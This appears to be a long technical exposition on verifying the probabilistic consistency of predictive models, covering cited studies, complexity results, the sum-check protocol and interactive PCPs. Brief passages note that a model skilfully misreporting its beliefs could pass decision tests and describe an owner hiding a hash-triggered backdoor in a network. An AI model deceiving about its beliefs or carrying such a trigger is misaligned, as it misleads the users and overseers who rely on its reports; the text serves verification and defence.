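A model's probabilities could be consistent with one another and still bear little relation to what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In one session they asked the model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In another they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

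If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the patient, adding the model's decision should not improve predictions of who is ill. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues measured the improvement by training a statistical predictor on the stated probabilities and then adding the decisions. This reduced the predictor's squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models, with wide margins of uncertainty. They also tested whether models became more likely to give a positive diagnosis as the stated probability rose. They found clear evidence of this in nine combinations and a clear violation in one.

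The same study compared each model's overall probability of illness with the average implied by its answers for subgroups of patients. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't necessarily the most consistent on this test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models on tasks where the prompt states the decision rule. The strongest model came closest to applying the rule to its own stated probability.

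A certificate that all of a predictor's probabilities fit one joint distribution would therefore not cover the decisions it makes in other sessions. Yamin and colleagues prove that passing the decision tests shows only that, on the cases tested, the model is indistinguishable from some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. A model that misreports its beliefs skilfully enough could pass.

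### A contradiction that random questions won't find

Even very strong systems fail in rare cases. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its rating should not change if White and Black swap pieces. The rating changed by more than 0.5 in fewer than one in 10,000 of the 400,000 positions tested. On a related test that rotated and reflected the board, they also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which generates new positions from those where the engine was most inconsistent. This search found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

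Such a search works because some positions nearly fail and so hint at where to look next. Emerson constructs predictors that give no such hints, starting from a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables. An assignment chooses yes or no for every variable. The formula is a tautology if it is true under all 2^n assignments, as "a or not a" is. Deciding whether a given formula is a tautology is a well-known hard problem, called TAUTOLOGY. Emerson turns the formula into two conditional distributions over x and y, each of which is a string of n bits:

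1. The string x also serves as an assignment for the formula.
2. Set p(x|y) = 1/2^n for every x and y.
3. If x makes the formula true, set p(y|x) = 1/2^n for every y.
4. If x makes the formula false, set p(y|x) = 2/(2^n + 1) when y = x, and 1/(2^n + 1) for every other y.

A circuit only slightly larger than the formula can compute these numbers. If the formula is a tautology, step 4 never applies, and the uniform joint distribution over pairs (x, y) matches both tables. If any assignment makes the formula false, no joint distribution matches both.

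The formula "a or b", for instance, has two variables and is false only when both are 0. Every entry of p(x|y) is 1/4, and p(y|x) looks like this:

| | y = 00 | y = 01 | y = 10 | y = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 00 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| x = 01 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x = 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x = 11 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the four-point condition for rows and columns 00 and 01, the entries of p(x|y) are equal and cancel. This leaves 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 on one side and 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10 on the other, so the tables contradict each other. A check that avoids row 00 compares only equal numbers, so it cannot detect the contradiction.

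Now let n be 100 and suppose that exactly one assignment makes the formula false. There are 2^100 rows, about 1.27 × 10^30, and only one is bad. A client who asks about a million random rows finds the bad one with probability

10^6 / 2^100 ≈ 8 × 10^-25.

This assumes that the client knows the construction and asks about the cell y = x, where the answer is about twice what it should be. A client who instead runs a million four-point checks on random rows and columns does far worse, because a check fails only if the bad string is among both its rows and its columns. The chance that any of the million checks fails is about 2.5 × 10^-54. Even the client who knows the construction, making a billion queries a second since the Big Bang, would have found the bad row with a probability of only about 1 in 3,000. These limits don't depend on unproven assumptions about computing. Every other row gives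 the same uniform answers, so a query that misses the bad row rules out one row and gives no information about the rest.

If the client draws a million checks at random and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million checks drawn the same way would fail. But three in a million of 2^100 rows is about 4 × 10^24 rows. Random checks can therefore bound how often a predictor contradicts itself on questions from a given source, but they can't show that it never does.

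The contradiction in Emerson's construction is a factor of two between numbers near 10^-30, so even a small absolute tolerance on probabilities would allow it. A small change to the construction makes the contradiction much larger. Let x describe a day by 100 yes-or-no facts, and let the predictor answer questions about rain and a late train on that day. On days that make the formula true, it gives the consistent tables from the previous section, with P(rain | late) = 0.8. On the one day that makes the formula false, it answers 0.6 instead, and at least one of the four answers would have to change by about three percentage points to restore consistency. If the joint distribution must give every kind of day some probability, then checking consistency to within two percentage points is as hard as TAUTOLOGY, and random questions are just as unlikely to reveal the problem.

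### What reading the circuit would achieve

A client with the weights can analyse the circuit itself as well as query it. Emerson's theorems concern how hard this analysis is in general. A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore solve the whole class quickly, which most researchers think is impossible for the classes discussed below.

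| Question about two conditional distributions given as circuits | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a joint distribution match them, if no probability is zero? | co-NP-complete |
| Does one match them weakly, or strongly, if zeros can occur? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, if every ratio of two joint probabilities must also be short enough to write down? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same as the second question, if a small circuit must also be able to compute the joint distribution? | Σ2P-complete |

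The result without zeros follows from the construction above, because TAUTOLOGY is co-NP-complete. The problem is also in co-NP, because four points that violate the four-point condition are a short, easily checked proof of inconsistency, though they can be hard to find.

When zeros are allowed, the problem is hard because of the long loops described in the previous section. Listing the cells of one loop could take exponential space. Emerson's algorithm instead follows the loop while storing only the starting cell, the current cell and some information about the product of ratios so far, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete because finding a path through an exponentially large network, described only by a small circuit, is already PSPACE-complete.

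The last question in the table asks whether there is a small circuit for the joint distribution such that, at every choice of points, the circuit's ratios agree with those in the tables. This puts the question in Σ2P, the class of claims of the form "there is a u such that, for every v, this easily checked statement holds". Σ2P lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers think it is smaller. Requiring a small circuit therefore seems to make the question easier, because each ratio can be checked locally, without following long loops.

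### Why the owner can't always hand over the joint distribution

If Σ2P and PSPACE differ, an honest owner can't always skip all this by giving the client the joint distribution, because some families of small predictors are perfectly consistent even though no small circuit computes their joint distributions. This is a corollary of Emerson's theorems. If every consistent pair of small circuits whose joint distribution has short ratios also had a small circuit for that joint distribution, then the last two questions in the table would always have the same answer, and Σ2P would equal PSPACE.

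In a simpler example of Emerson's, even one probability is too long to write down. The variables x and y range over the whole numbers from 0 to 2^n − 1, and the non-empty cells form a chain: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on. Both tables contain only the numbers 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and they make each cell half as likely as the one before. The chain has no loop where a contradiction could arise, so the tables are consistent. For n = 2 the chain has seven cells with relative weights from 64 down to 1, so the last cell has probability 1/127. For n = 100 the chain has about 2.5 × 10^30 cells, and the denominator of the last cell's exact probability has about that many binary digits.

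Both results involve zeros. Without them, the formula in the previous section gives the joint distribution up to a constant factor, and a circuit for it is only slightly larger than the predictor's. The owner can give the client this circuit, but the formula guarantees agreement with only one of the two tables. The client must still check that it agrees with the other at every one of exponentially many points, which is again a co-NP claim.

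### Hard cases and trained networks

If the usual beliefs about complexity classes are right, Emerson's worst-case theorems imply that no fast method can decide consistency for every circuit. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to check. Existing software settles many instances of TAUTOLOGY with thousands of variables. Some networks may also have a structure that makes consistency easy to check. For example, a predictor that calculates every answer exactly from one stored joint distribution is consistent by design.

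Emerson points to probabilistic circuits, which restrict how a model may combine its inputs so that exact probability calculations remain fast. The restrictions make these circuits less flexible, as they can't represent everything that general circuits can. Emerson argues that a designer who wants a predictor to be both fast and flexible must expect it to contradict itself sometimes. The corollary also gives a reason to build predictors directly from conditional probabilities, since requiring a small circuit for the joint distribution would exclude some consistent predictors.

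Worst cases matter more when the client doesn't trust the owner, because the owner can create one deliberately. For example, the owner could add a small circuit to a trained network so that one answer changes when the input contains a secret 100-bit string. The circuit could store only a cryptographic hash of the string, which is easy to compute from the string but impractical to reverse. Even a client who has all the weights and recognises the circuit would then have no practical way to find an input that triggers it.

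## How can a few evaluations of a circuit settle a claim about every input?

A client who searches 2^100 rows for a single bad one has almost no chance of finding it, even with all the weights. A prover can still convince the client that no bad row exists. The two first rewrite the claim about every input as a claim about one sum, then use polynomials to reduce that claim to one about a single value that the client can compute.

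The formula "a or b" from the previous section is false only when both variables are 0. If we count 1 for each assignment that makes it true and 0 for each that makes it false, the sum over its four assignments is 3. The false claim that the formula is a tautology is therefore equivalent to the claim that the sum is 4. For a formula with 100 variables, the sum is 2^100 if the formula is a tautology and 2^100 − 1 if exactly one assignment makes it false. A client can't add up that many terms, but the sum-check protocol exposes even a difference of 1.

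### Arithmetic in a finite field

The protocol uses a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual rules. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime. After each addition, subtraction or multiplication, one divides by p and keeps the remainder. When p = 17, for example, 9 + 12 = 21 becomes 4, and −7 becomes 10. Dividing by 5 is then the same as multiplying by 7, because 5 × 7 = 35 becomes 1.

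Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, and the numbers never exceed a fixed length. The verifier can also pick a number from the field uniformly at random, which is impossible with the set of all whole numbers.

As in school algebra, a non-zero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros. If it is zero at r, dividing it by (X − r) leaves a polynomial of degree d − 1. Any other zero is also a zero of this smaller polynomial, because in a field a product is zero only if one of its factors is. After at most d divisions, no zeros remain. (This limit fails if the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 8, X² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7.) Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, since their difference is zero wherever they agree.

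### Turning gates into polynomials

Arithmetization turns a circuit into a polynomial by replacing each logical gate with a formula that gives the same result on bits.

| Gate | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| exactly one of a and b | a + b − 2ab |

The formula "x1 or x2" becomes the polynomial g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2. Evaluating a larger circuit's polynomial at a point means working through the gates in order, which takes about as many steps as running the circuit once.

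The resulting polynomial is an extension of the circuit's function, meaning that it agrees with the function on all ordinary inputs and also has values elsewhere. A function has many extensions. For example, the circuits "a and a" and "a" compute the same function, but they become the polynomials a² and a. These are equal when a is 0 or 1, while at a = 5 they are 8 and 5 modulo 17. The prover and the verifier therefore have to agree on a particular circuit, not just on the function it computes.

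If the degree is small, the polynomial is a low-degree extension. One can also build such an extension directly from a table of values, without a circuit. For a function f of two bits, it is

F(x1, x2) = f(0,0)(1 − x1)(1 − x2) + f(0,1)(1 − x1)x2 + f(1,0)x1(1 − x2) + f(1,1)x1x2.

At each ordinary input, one of the four products of x's is 1 and the others are 0, so F equals f there. F is the multilinear extension of f, the only extension in which no variable appears with a power above 1. For "a or b", F simplifies to g. For n variables, the formula has 2^n terms.

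### How a single wrong value spreads

Suppose someone changes the table for "a or b" so that the value at (0, 0) is 1 instead of 0. All four values are now 1, and the multilinear extension is the constant 1. The difference between the false polynomial and the true one is

1 − g(x1, x2) = (1 − x1)(1 − x2).

On ordinary inputs, the two polynomials differ at one point in four. Modulo 17, there are 17² = 289 points, and the polynomials agree only at the 33 points where x1 or x2 is 1. Checking a random point therefore detects the change with probability 256/289, or about 89%.

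The general rule is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any one term, so x1x2 has total degree 2. Let P be a non-zero polynomial of total degree d, and draw each coordinate of a point r at random from a set of N numbers in the field. Then

Pr[P(r) = 0] ≤ d / N.

In the example the lemma gives at most 2/17 = 34/289, and the true figure is 33/289.

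To prove the lemma, let k be the highest power of x1 in P, and let C be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies it. The total degree of C is at most d − k. If the other coordinates are drawn first, they make C zero with probability at most (d − k)/N, by the same lemma for one variable fewer. If C isn't zero, P becomes a polynomial of degree k in x1 alone, and x1 is one of its zeros with probability at most k/N. The two bounds add up to d/N, so P is zero at the random point with at most that probability.

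The number of ordinary inputs doesn't appear in the bound. If one row among 2^100 is bad, the difference between the multilinear extensions has total degree 100. With a prime near 2^61, a check at a random point misses the bad row with probability at most 100/2^61, about 4 × 10^-17. The field has to be large, since modulo 17 the same difference would be non-zero at only 0.2% of points.

The client can't check a tautology alone by evaluating the circuit's polynomial at one random point, because a tautology's polynomial isn't generally the constant 1. For example, the formula "a or not a" becomes 1 − a + a², which is 1 at both ordinary inputs, 0 and 1, but 3 at a = 2. The multilinear extension of a tautology is the constant 1, but computing its value from the table takes 2^100 steps. The client therefore needs a prover to connect the polynomial it can easily compute with the values on ordinary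 inputs.

### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's protocol connects a few evaluations of a circuit to a claim about every input. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2, over the four inputs where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, add up to 3 modulo 17.

1. The prover sends the polynomial X + 1 and claims that it equals g(X, 0) + g(X, 1).
2. The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. It draws a random number, 5, and computes 5 + 1 = 6. The claim is now that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
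3. The prover sends 5 − 4Y and claims that it equals g(5, Y).
4. The verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6, as claimed. It draws 3 and computes 5 − 12 = −7 = 10. The claim is now that g(5, 3) = 10.
5. The verifier evaluates g itself. It gets 5 + 3 − 15 = −7 = 10, and accepts.

Each round replaces one variable with a random number, which halves the number of terms in the sum. With 100 variables, 100 rounds reduce 2^100 terms to one. An honest prover with a true claim always passes, a property called perfect completeness.

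Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. The verifier will reject at once unless the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover can't send the correct polynomial, X + 1, whose values add up to 3. A natural choice is the constant 2, which an honest prover would send if the formula were a tautology. This constant agrees with X + 1 only at X = 1. If the verifier draws 5, the prover has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 2, when the true value is 6.

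In the second round the correct polynomial is 5 − 4Y. If the prover sends it, the verifier gets 5 + 1 = 6 instead of 2 and rejects. If the prover sends the constant 1, the check passes, because 1 + 1 = 2. The verifier then draws 3, which commits the prover to the claim that g(5, 3) = 1. The verifier computes g(5, 3) = 10 and rejects.

The lie succeeds only if a random draw hits a point where the false polynomial agrees with the correct one. Each polynomial has degree at most 1, so in each round they agree at no more than one point. The chance of success is therefore at most 1/17 per round and at most 2/17 over both rounds. The exact maximum is 1/17 + 16/17 × 1/17 = 33/289, because a prover can answer honestly in the second round if the first draw hits the point of agreement.

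This argument depends on the order of the messages. If the prover knew in advance that the first draw would be 5, it could send 11 − X. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 10, which add up to 21 = 4 (mod 17). Its value at 5 is 6, which is the true value of g(5, 0) + g(5, 1). The prover could then finish honestly and would always pass.

The verifier also has to limit the degree of each polynomial the prover sends. Modulo 17, X^16 is 1 for every X except 0, so the polynomial X + 2 − X^16 equals X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where it is 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. A verifier who accepted it would miss the lie in the first round with probability 16/17. An honest prover's polynomial never has a higher degree than g has in that round's variable, so the verifier rejects any polynomial that does.

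### How large the field must be

For a polynomial with n variables and degree at most d in each, the same argument gives

soundness error ≤ nd / p.

To reduce the error to 2^-40, or about one in a trillion, p has to be at least nd × 2^40.

| Variables | Degree in each | Smallest p for an error of 2^-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 2.2 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 3 | about 3.3 × 10^14 |
| 10,000 | 3 | about 3.3 × 10^16 |

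Numbers modulo the largest of these primes fit in 55 bits. One can also keep a small field and repeat the protocol. In the example modulo 17, repeating it for a total of 13 independent runs reduces the bound from 2/17 to below 2^-40. Implementations often use fields with between 2^128 and 2^256 elements.

The verifier does little work. In each round it reads at most d + 1 numbers and sends one, and at the end it evaluates g once. But the honest prover has to add up all the terms. Thaler, in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, notes that in many applications the prover's work is proportional to the number of terms. That is manageable for a million terms but not for 2^100, so an owner with a good model might be unable to carry out the proof.

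### Proving that a function is zero everywhere

A plain sum isn't always enough to settle a claim about every input. The arithmetic is modulo p, so if p is 17, a count of 17 bad inputs comes out as 0. Choosing p larger than 2^n prevents this when the sum counts bad inputs. Errors can also cancel. If a function should be zero everywhere but is 3 at (0, 0) and −3 at (1, 1), its sum is still 0. The four-point condition has this problem because swapping x1 and x2 turns its left side into its right side, so the differences between the two sides add up to zero for any pair of tables, consistent or not.

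Random weights solve both problems. The verifier draws a random point r, and the prover has to show that the multilinear extension of the function is zero at r. This is again a sum over all ordinary inputs, in which the value at each input has a weight that depends on r. At r = (5, 3), modulo 17, the weights are:

| Input | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − 5)(1 − 3) | 8 |
| (0, 1) | (1 − 5) × 3 | 5 |
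| (1, 0) | 5 × (1 − 3) | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 5 × 3 | 15 |

With these weights the two errors no longer cancel, because 3 × 8 − 3 × 15 = −21 = 13. In general, if the function is non-zero anywhere, its multilinear extension is a non-zero polynomial of total degree at most n, and by Schwartz–Zippel it is zero at r with probability at most n/p. The parties then run the sum-check protocol on the weighted sum. The weights add 1 to the degree in each variable, so the probability of accepting a false claim is at most n/p + n(d + 1)/p.

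### The last evaluation

At the end of the example, the verifier had to know g(5, 3). A customer who can only send prompts and read answers can't get this value, because they can learn g's value only at the ordinary inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Drawing only zeros and ones would avoid this problem but make the protocol nearly useless. The prover who claims that the sum is 4 would then be caught only if both draws were 0, which happens a quarter of the time. With n variables and one bad input, the chance of catching the prover would be 1 in 2^n, the same as for testing a single random input. In the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, N would be 2, so the bound would be d/2, which gives no guarantee once d is 2 or more.

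A customer could in principle work out g(5, 3) from ordinary answers, using the weights in the table above, but would need all four answers. The values 0, 1, 1 and 1 give 5 + 7 + 15 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. If the customer hasn't asked about (0, 0), that answer could also be 1, which would make the total 10 + 8 = 18, or 1 modulo 17, the value the dishonest prover claimed. For 100 variables the customer would need 2^100 answers, so the black-box access that Kolli and Anand hope to rely on is not enough for this protocol.

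The verifier needs the polynomial form of the circuit, with its gates and weights, only for this last step. Until then it needs to know only the polynomial's degree in each variable, since all its messages are random numbers. An auditor could therefore conduct every round without seeing the weights, but can't rely on the prover for the value at the end, because a dishonest prover would claim that g(5, 3) is 1 and the verifier would accept the proof.

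### Deep circuits, layer by layer

The protocol as described works well for formulas, in which each gate's result feeds into only one other gate. A formula with S occurrences of variables becomes a polynomial of total degree at most S. A circuit can reuse an intermediate result, so the degree can double with every layer of multiplication gates. After 40 such layers it can reach 2^40, so a single message from the prover could contain about a trillion coefficients, and after 100 layers the message could be too long to write down.

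Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol avoids high degrees by giving each layer of the circuit its own polynomial. In a small example, the circuit has inputs 2 and 3. In the middle layer, gate 0 adds them to get 5, and gate 1 multiplies them to get 6. The output gate multiplies these results to get 30, which is 13 modulo 17.

The multilinear extension of the middle layer is W(z) = 5(1 − z) + 6z = 5 + z, where z stands for the gate's label. The prover states that the output is 13 and sends 5 + z. The verifier checks that W(0) × W(1) = 5 × 6 = 13, draws 4, and is left with the claim that W(4) = 9. There is no gate number 4, but the value depends on both gates:

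W(4) = (1 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = −15 + 24 = 9.

The verifier knows the inputs and the wiring, so it can compute the right-hand side itself, and it accepts. A prover could claim an output of 1 by saying that the gates give 5 and 7, since 35 = 1. It would then have to send 5 + 2z, which gives 13 at z = 4, where the correct value is 9. The verifier would miss this lie only if it drew z = 0. Checking one gate chosen at random would miss a single wrong gate half the time here, and nearly always in a layer of a million gates.

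For larger circuits, number the layers from the output downwards and let W_i be the multilinear extension of the gate values in layer i. Let add_i(a, b, c) be 1 if gate a in layer i adds gates b and c of the next layer, and 0 otherwise. Define mult_i in the same way for multiplication, and extend both to polynomials. Then

W_i(z) = sum over b and c of add_i(z, b, c) × [W_{i+1}(b) + W_{i+1}(c)] + mult_i(z, b, c) × W_{i+1}(b) × W_{i+1}(c).

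The sum runs over the labels of gates. In a layer of a million gates each label has 20 bits, so b and c together have 40 variables, and the degree in each is at most 2. The parties work down the circuit as follows:

1. The sum-check protocol reduces the claim about W_i at one point to claims about W_{i+1} at two random points.
2. The prover sends the polynomial that W_{i+1} forms along the line through these two points.
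3. The verifier checks its values at the two points, draws a third point on the line at random, and is left with one claim about W_{i+1}.
4. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the inputs, whose polynomial the verifier can evaluate itself.

The soundness error is at most proportional to the number of layers times the label length, divided by p. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this soundness as based on counting zeros, which is not enough when the arithmetic involves rounding.

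To prove something about every input, the parties can apply the same protocol to an imaginary circuit with 2^n copies of the model, one for each input. A gate's label consists of the n bits of the input and a few dozen more for the gate's position in the copy. If the output should be zero in every copy, the verifier draws a random point r and starts from the claim that W_0(r) = 0. Every W_i has degree 1 in each input bit, however deep the circuit is. The bottom layer is simple because copy x receives the bits of x and the same weights as every other copy. All the copies have the same wiring, so the verifier needs to know it for only one of them.

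The verifier must still evaluate the wiring and weight polynomials at random points outside the ordinary labels, so it again needs more than query access. The prover must still compute the gate values in all 2^n copies.

*Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) describes a protocol that works gate by gate instead. If the prover claims a value for "A and B" at some point of the field, it also sends the values of A and B at that point, and the verifier checks that their product equals the claimed value. Extra rounds keep the degree low. For example, X² and X have the same values at 0 and 1, so a prover can replace a claim about X with one about X². To support the claim that X is 5 at the point 5, the prover sends X². The verifier checks that the straight line through the values of X² at 0 and 1 equals 5 at the point 5. It then draws a new point, 3, and continues with the claim that X² is 9 there.

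### Extra variables for the gates

Another way to avoid high degrees is to introduce a new variable for the result of every gate. If w is the result of "a and b", the polynomial

E(w, a, b) = w × ab + (1 − w)(1 − ab)

is 1 when w is correct and 0 when it isn't, for all bits. One multiplies these polynomials for all the gates, multiplies the product by the variable for the circuit's output, and sums over all the inputs and all the new variables. For any input, only one set of gate results is correct, and every other set contributes zero. The sum therefore still counts the inputs for which the output is 1.

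Each gate raises the degree by at most 1 in each of three variables. For a circuit with S gates, the degrees in all the variables add up to at most 3S + 1, no matter how deep the circuit is, so the soundness error is at most (3S + 1)/p. For a trillion gates, an error of 2^-40 requires a p of about 82 bits. But the sum-check protocol needs one round per variable, or more than a trillion rounds for this circuit. In the layer-by-layer protocol, the number of rounds grows only with the circuit's depth and the length of the labels.

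The prover could instead supply the gate results, so that the parties don't need to sum over them. The verifier would then check that every gate equation, such as w − ab = 0, holds. If the prover sent all the results, the verifier would have to read one number per gate. ZKProof (2020) notes that the sum-check protocol by itself doesn't shorten proofs of this kind, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can. Combining the protocol with a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the list of results, makes the proofs short, but secure only against provers with limited computing power.

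The prover can also write the gate results as a low-degree polynomial and fix a table of its values, and the verifier reads only a few entries. The gate equations then become the claim that certain polynomials are zero at every point of a grid. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* that checking this claim used to require the sum-check protocol, which later work replaced with extra polynomials from the prover.

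The replacement works because a polynomial in one variable is zero at both 0 and 1 exactly when it is a multiple of X(X − 1). For the tautology "a or not a", the polynomial minus 1 is a² − a, which is a(a − 1) times 1. The prover supplies the multiplier, here 1, and the verifier compares the two sides at a random point. At a = 5, working modulo 17, the left side is 4 − 1 = 3 and the right side is 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 = 3. With more variables, the prover supplies one multiplier for each, and the verifier also has to test that the tables contain low-degree polynomials.

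An interactive PCP combines a fixed proof string of this kind with further questions to the prover. Couteau and colleagues say that Paradise and colleagues' proof of approximate consistency takes this form.

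## How does the proof of probabilistic consistency work?

In *How to Verify Probabilistic Consistency of Predictive Models* (August 2026), Paradise, Richardson, Bengio and Goldwasser construct an interactive PCP for predictors. According to Couteau and colleagues, it lets a polynomial-time verifier check that conditional-probability claims, given as circuits, are approximately consistent with some joint distribution. Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), a short notice of the paper under its first title, gives AI safety as the motive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also tries to derive safety from honest prediction.

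Neither description includes the distance measure, the number of rounds, the length of the proof string or the error probabilities. The protocol below is therefore a general one, built from standard techniques. It fits Couteau and colleagues' description, but Paradise and colleagues' protocol may differ from it at any step.

### A proof string and a conversation

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is written so that a verifier can check it by reading a few places at random. In an ordinary written proof, such as a three-colouring of a huge map, a verifier who looks at a few borders will almost certainly miss a single mistake. The prover therefore writes the colouring as a table of values of low-degree polynomials, so that one bad border makes some polynomial non-zero at almost every point.

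An interactive PCP, which Kalai and Raz introduced in 2008, adds a conversation between the prover and the verifier. The prover fixes the string before it sees any of the verifier's random choices. The verifier then questions the prover, reads a few entries of the string, and accepts or rejects. The prover can adapt its answers to the questions but can't change the string. Its efficiency depends on the length of the string, the number of entries the verifier reads and the length of the conversation.

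The conversation allows a shorter string. Without it, the string usually has to encode both the evidence and the whole computation that checks it. Das and colleagues construct interactive PCPs for circuits in which the string encodes only the evidence. The string's length is polynomial in the length of the evidence, the circuit's depth and the logarithm of the number of gates. For a soundness error of ε, the verifier reads a number of bits proportional to log(2/ε), so each halving of the error adds a fixed number of bits.

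For a predictor, the evidence is a joint distribution that fits its answers. With n yes-or-no variables, this is a table of 2^n probabilities, so the string is enormous, but it doesn't also have to record how those probabilities add up for every possible question.

### The claims as circuits

Give every question a label q, a string of m bits. For a question about the probability of A given B, the claims consist of circuits that do the following:

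- Given q and a world w, one circuit computes whether B happens in w, and another computes whether A does.
- Given q, a third circuit computes the predictor's answer as a fraction c/D.

The third circuit is the predictor. Emerson represents predictors by circuits of additions and multiplications with two outputs, a numerator and a denominator. He requires that no gate's value have more binary digits than the circuit's size. Without this limit, a circuit could start with 2, square the result 100 times, and produce a number with about 10^30 binary digits. With an added gate that picks the larger of two numbers, these circuits can simulate neural networks that replace negative numbers with zero.

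The verifier has the circuits but can't go through 2^m questions. Even one question is hard to check against a joint distribution, because the check requires a sum over all the worlds. Emerson notes that this is true even when the distribution has a short description. In a Bayesian network, which describes a joint distribution by how each variable depends on a few others, computing a conditional probability is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

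### When an ordinary interactive proof is enough

For two tables without zeros, an ordinary interactive proof can establish exact consistency without involving a joint distribution. Consistency requires the difference between the two sides of the four-point condition to be zero for every x1, x2, y1 and y2, which a prover can show using the random weights from the previous section. At the end, the verifier computes the difference at one random point by evaluating each table's circuit at four points.

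When the tables contain zeros, the problem is PSPACE-complete and, since IP = PSPACE, still has an interactive proof. This proof is more cumbersome because the prover has to defend a computation that follows exponentially long loops.

Questions about arbitrary events are harder still. If E and F can't both happen, the claim that E has probability 1/2 given "E or F" forces E and F to be equally likely. Such claims can be combined to build logic gates. A reference world has probability t, and other worlds represent the wires of a circuit, with probability t for "true" and 0 for "false". The claim that worlds a and b together are as likely as the reference world makes b the negation of a. Three more claims of this kind, with a few spare worlds to absorb differences, make an "and" gate.

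Small circuits can therefore describe a set of claims that is consistent exactly when some exponentially large circuit outputs 1. This makes checking exact consistency for arbitrary events as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Most researchers think the class of such problems, EXP, is larger than PSPACE, in which case no ordinary interactive proof covers all of these consistency claims. Interactive PCPs cover them all, because a verifier with access to a fixed string can check any claim in NEXP, which contains EXP.

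A fixed string also makes approximate consistency easier to prove. A predictor that rounds its answers will usually fail the exact four-point condition, though a joint distribution may come very close to every answer. The most direct way to prove that such a distribution exists is to produce it, and the string lets the prover do that without the verifier having to read the distribution.

### The protocol in outline

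1. The prover writes a joint distribution as a table of whole numbers, one for each world, and fixes a string that contains the values of the table's low-degree extension.
2. The verifier tests that the string is close to a low-degree polynomial.
3. The verifier draws random weights, which combine all the predictor's claims into one claim about a sum.
4. The sum-check protocol reduces that claim to a claim about one point.
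5. The verifier reads the string at that point, evaluates the claims' circuits there, and compares the result with the prover's claim.

The train example illustrates steps 2 to 5, with x1 = 1 for rain and x2 = 1 for a late train. The predictor gives the two consistent tables used earlier, and the weights that matched them are the counts: 9 for a dry day with the train on time, 4 for a rainy day with a late train, and 1 for each of the other two worlds.

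Let the arithmetic be modulo the prime 1,009. The multilinear extension of the counts is

M(x1, x2) = 9 − 8x1 − 8x2 + 11x1x2,

and the string lists its value at all 1009² = 1,018,081 points. Only four of those entries are counts. (Negative numbers below stand for their remainders, so −8 means 1,001.)

### Testing the string

A dishonest prover can fill the string with any numbers, such as suitable counts in the four ordinary places and unrelated numbers everywhere else. Because the verifier reads random places, it would then learn nothing about the counts. It therefore needs evidence that the entries are all values of one low-degree polynomial.

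The low-degree test looks at the string along a random line. M has total degree 2, so its values along any line form a polynomial of degree at most 2, which three of them determine. A fourth value therefore provides a check. Suppose the verifier starts at (2, 3) and moves one step in each coordinate at a time:

| Point | (2, 3) | (3, 4) | (4, 5) | (5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 35 | 85 | 157 | 251 |

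The entries rise by 50, 72 and 94, and these rises grow by a constant 22, as a polynomial of degree 2 requires. If the prover had written 160 instead of 157, the rises would be 50, 75 and 91, which grow by 25 and then 16, so the verifier would reject.

In general, the verifier picks the starting point and direction at random, and for degree d it reads d + 2 evenly spaced points. Rubinfeld and Sudan proved that a string that often passes this test must be close to a polynomial of degree d. For d = 2, a string that differs from every such polynomial in more than 1/16 of its entries fails each test with probability above 1/32. After 900 tests, which read 3,600 entries, the verifier has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing such a string.

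At higher degrees, this test has to read many more entries of the string, but interacting with the prover can reduce that to one entry per test. The verifier sends the prover a random line, asks for the polynomial along it, and compares that polynomial with the string at one random point on the line.

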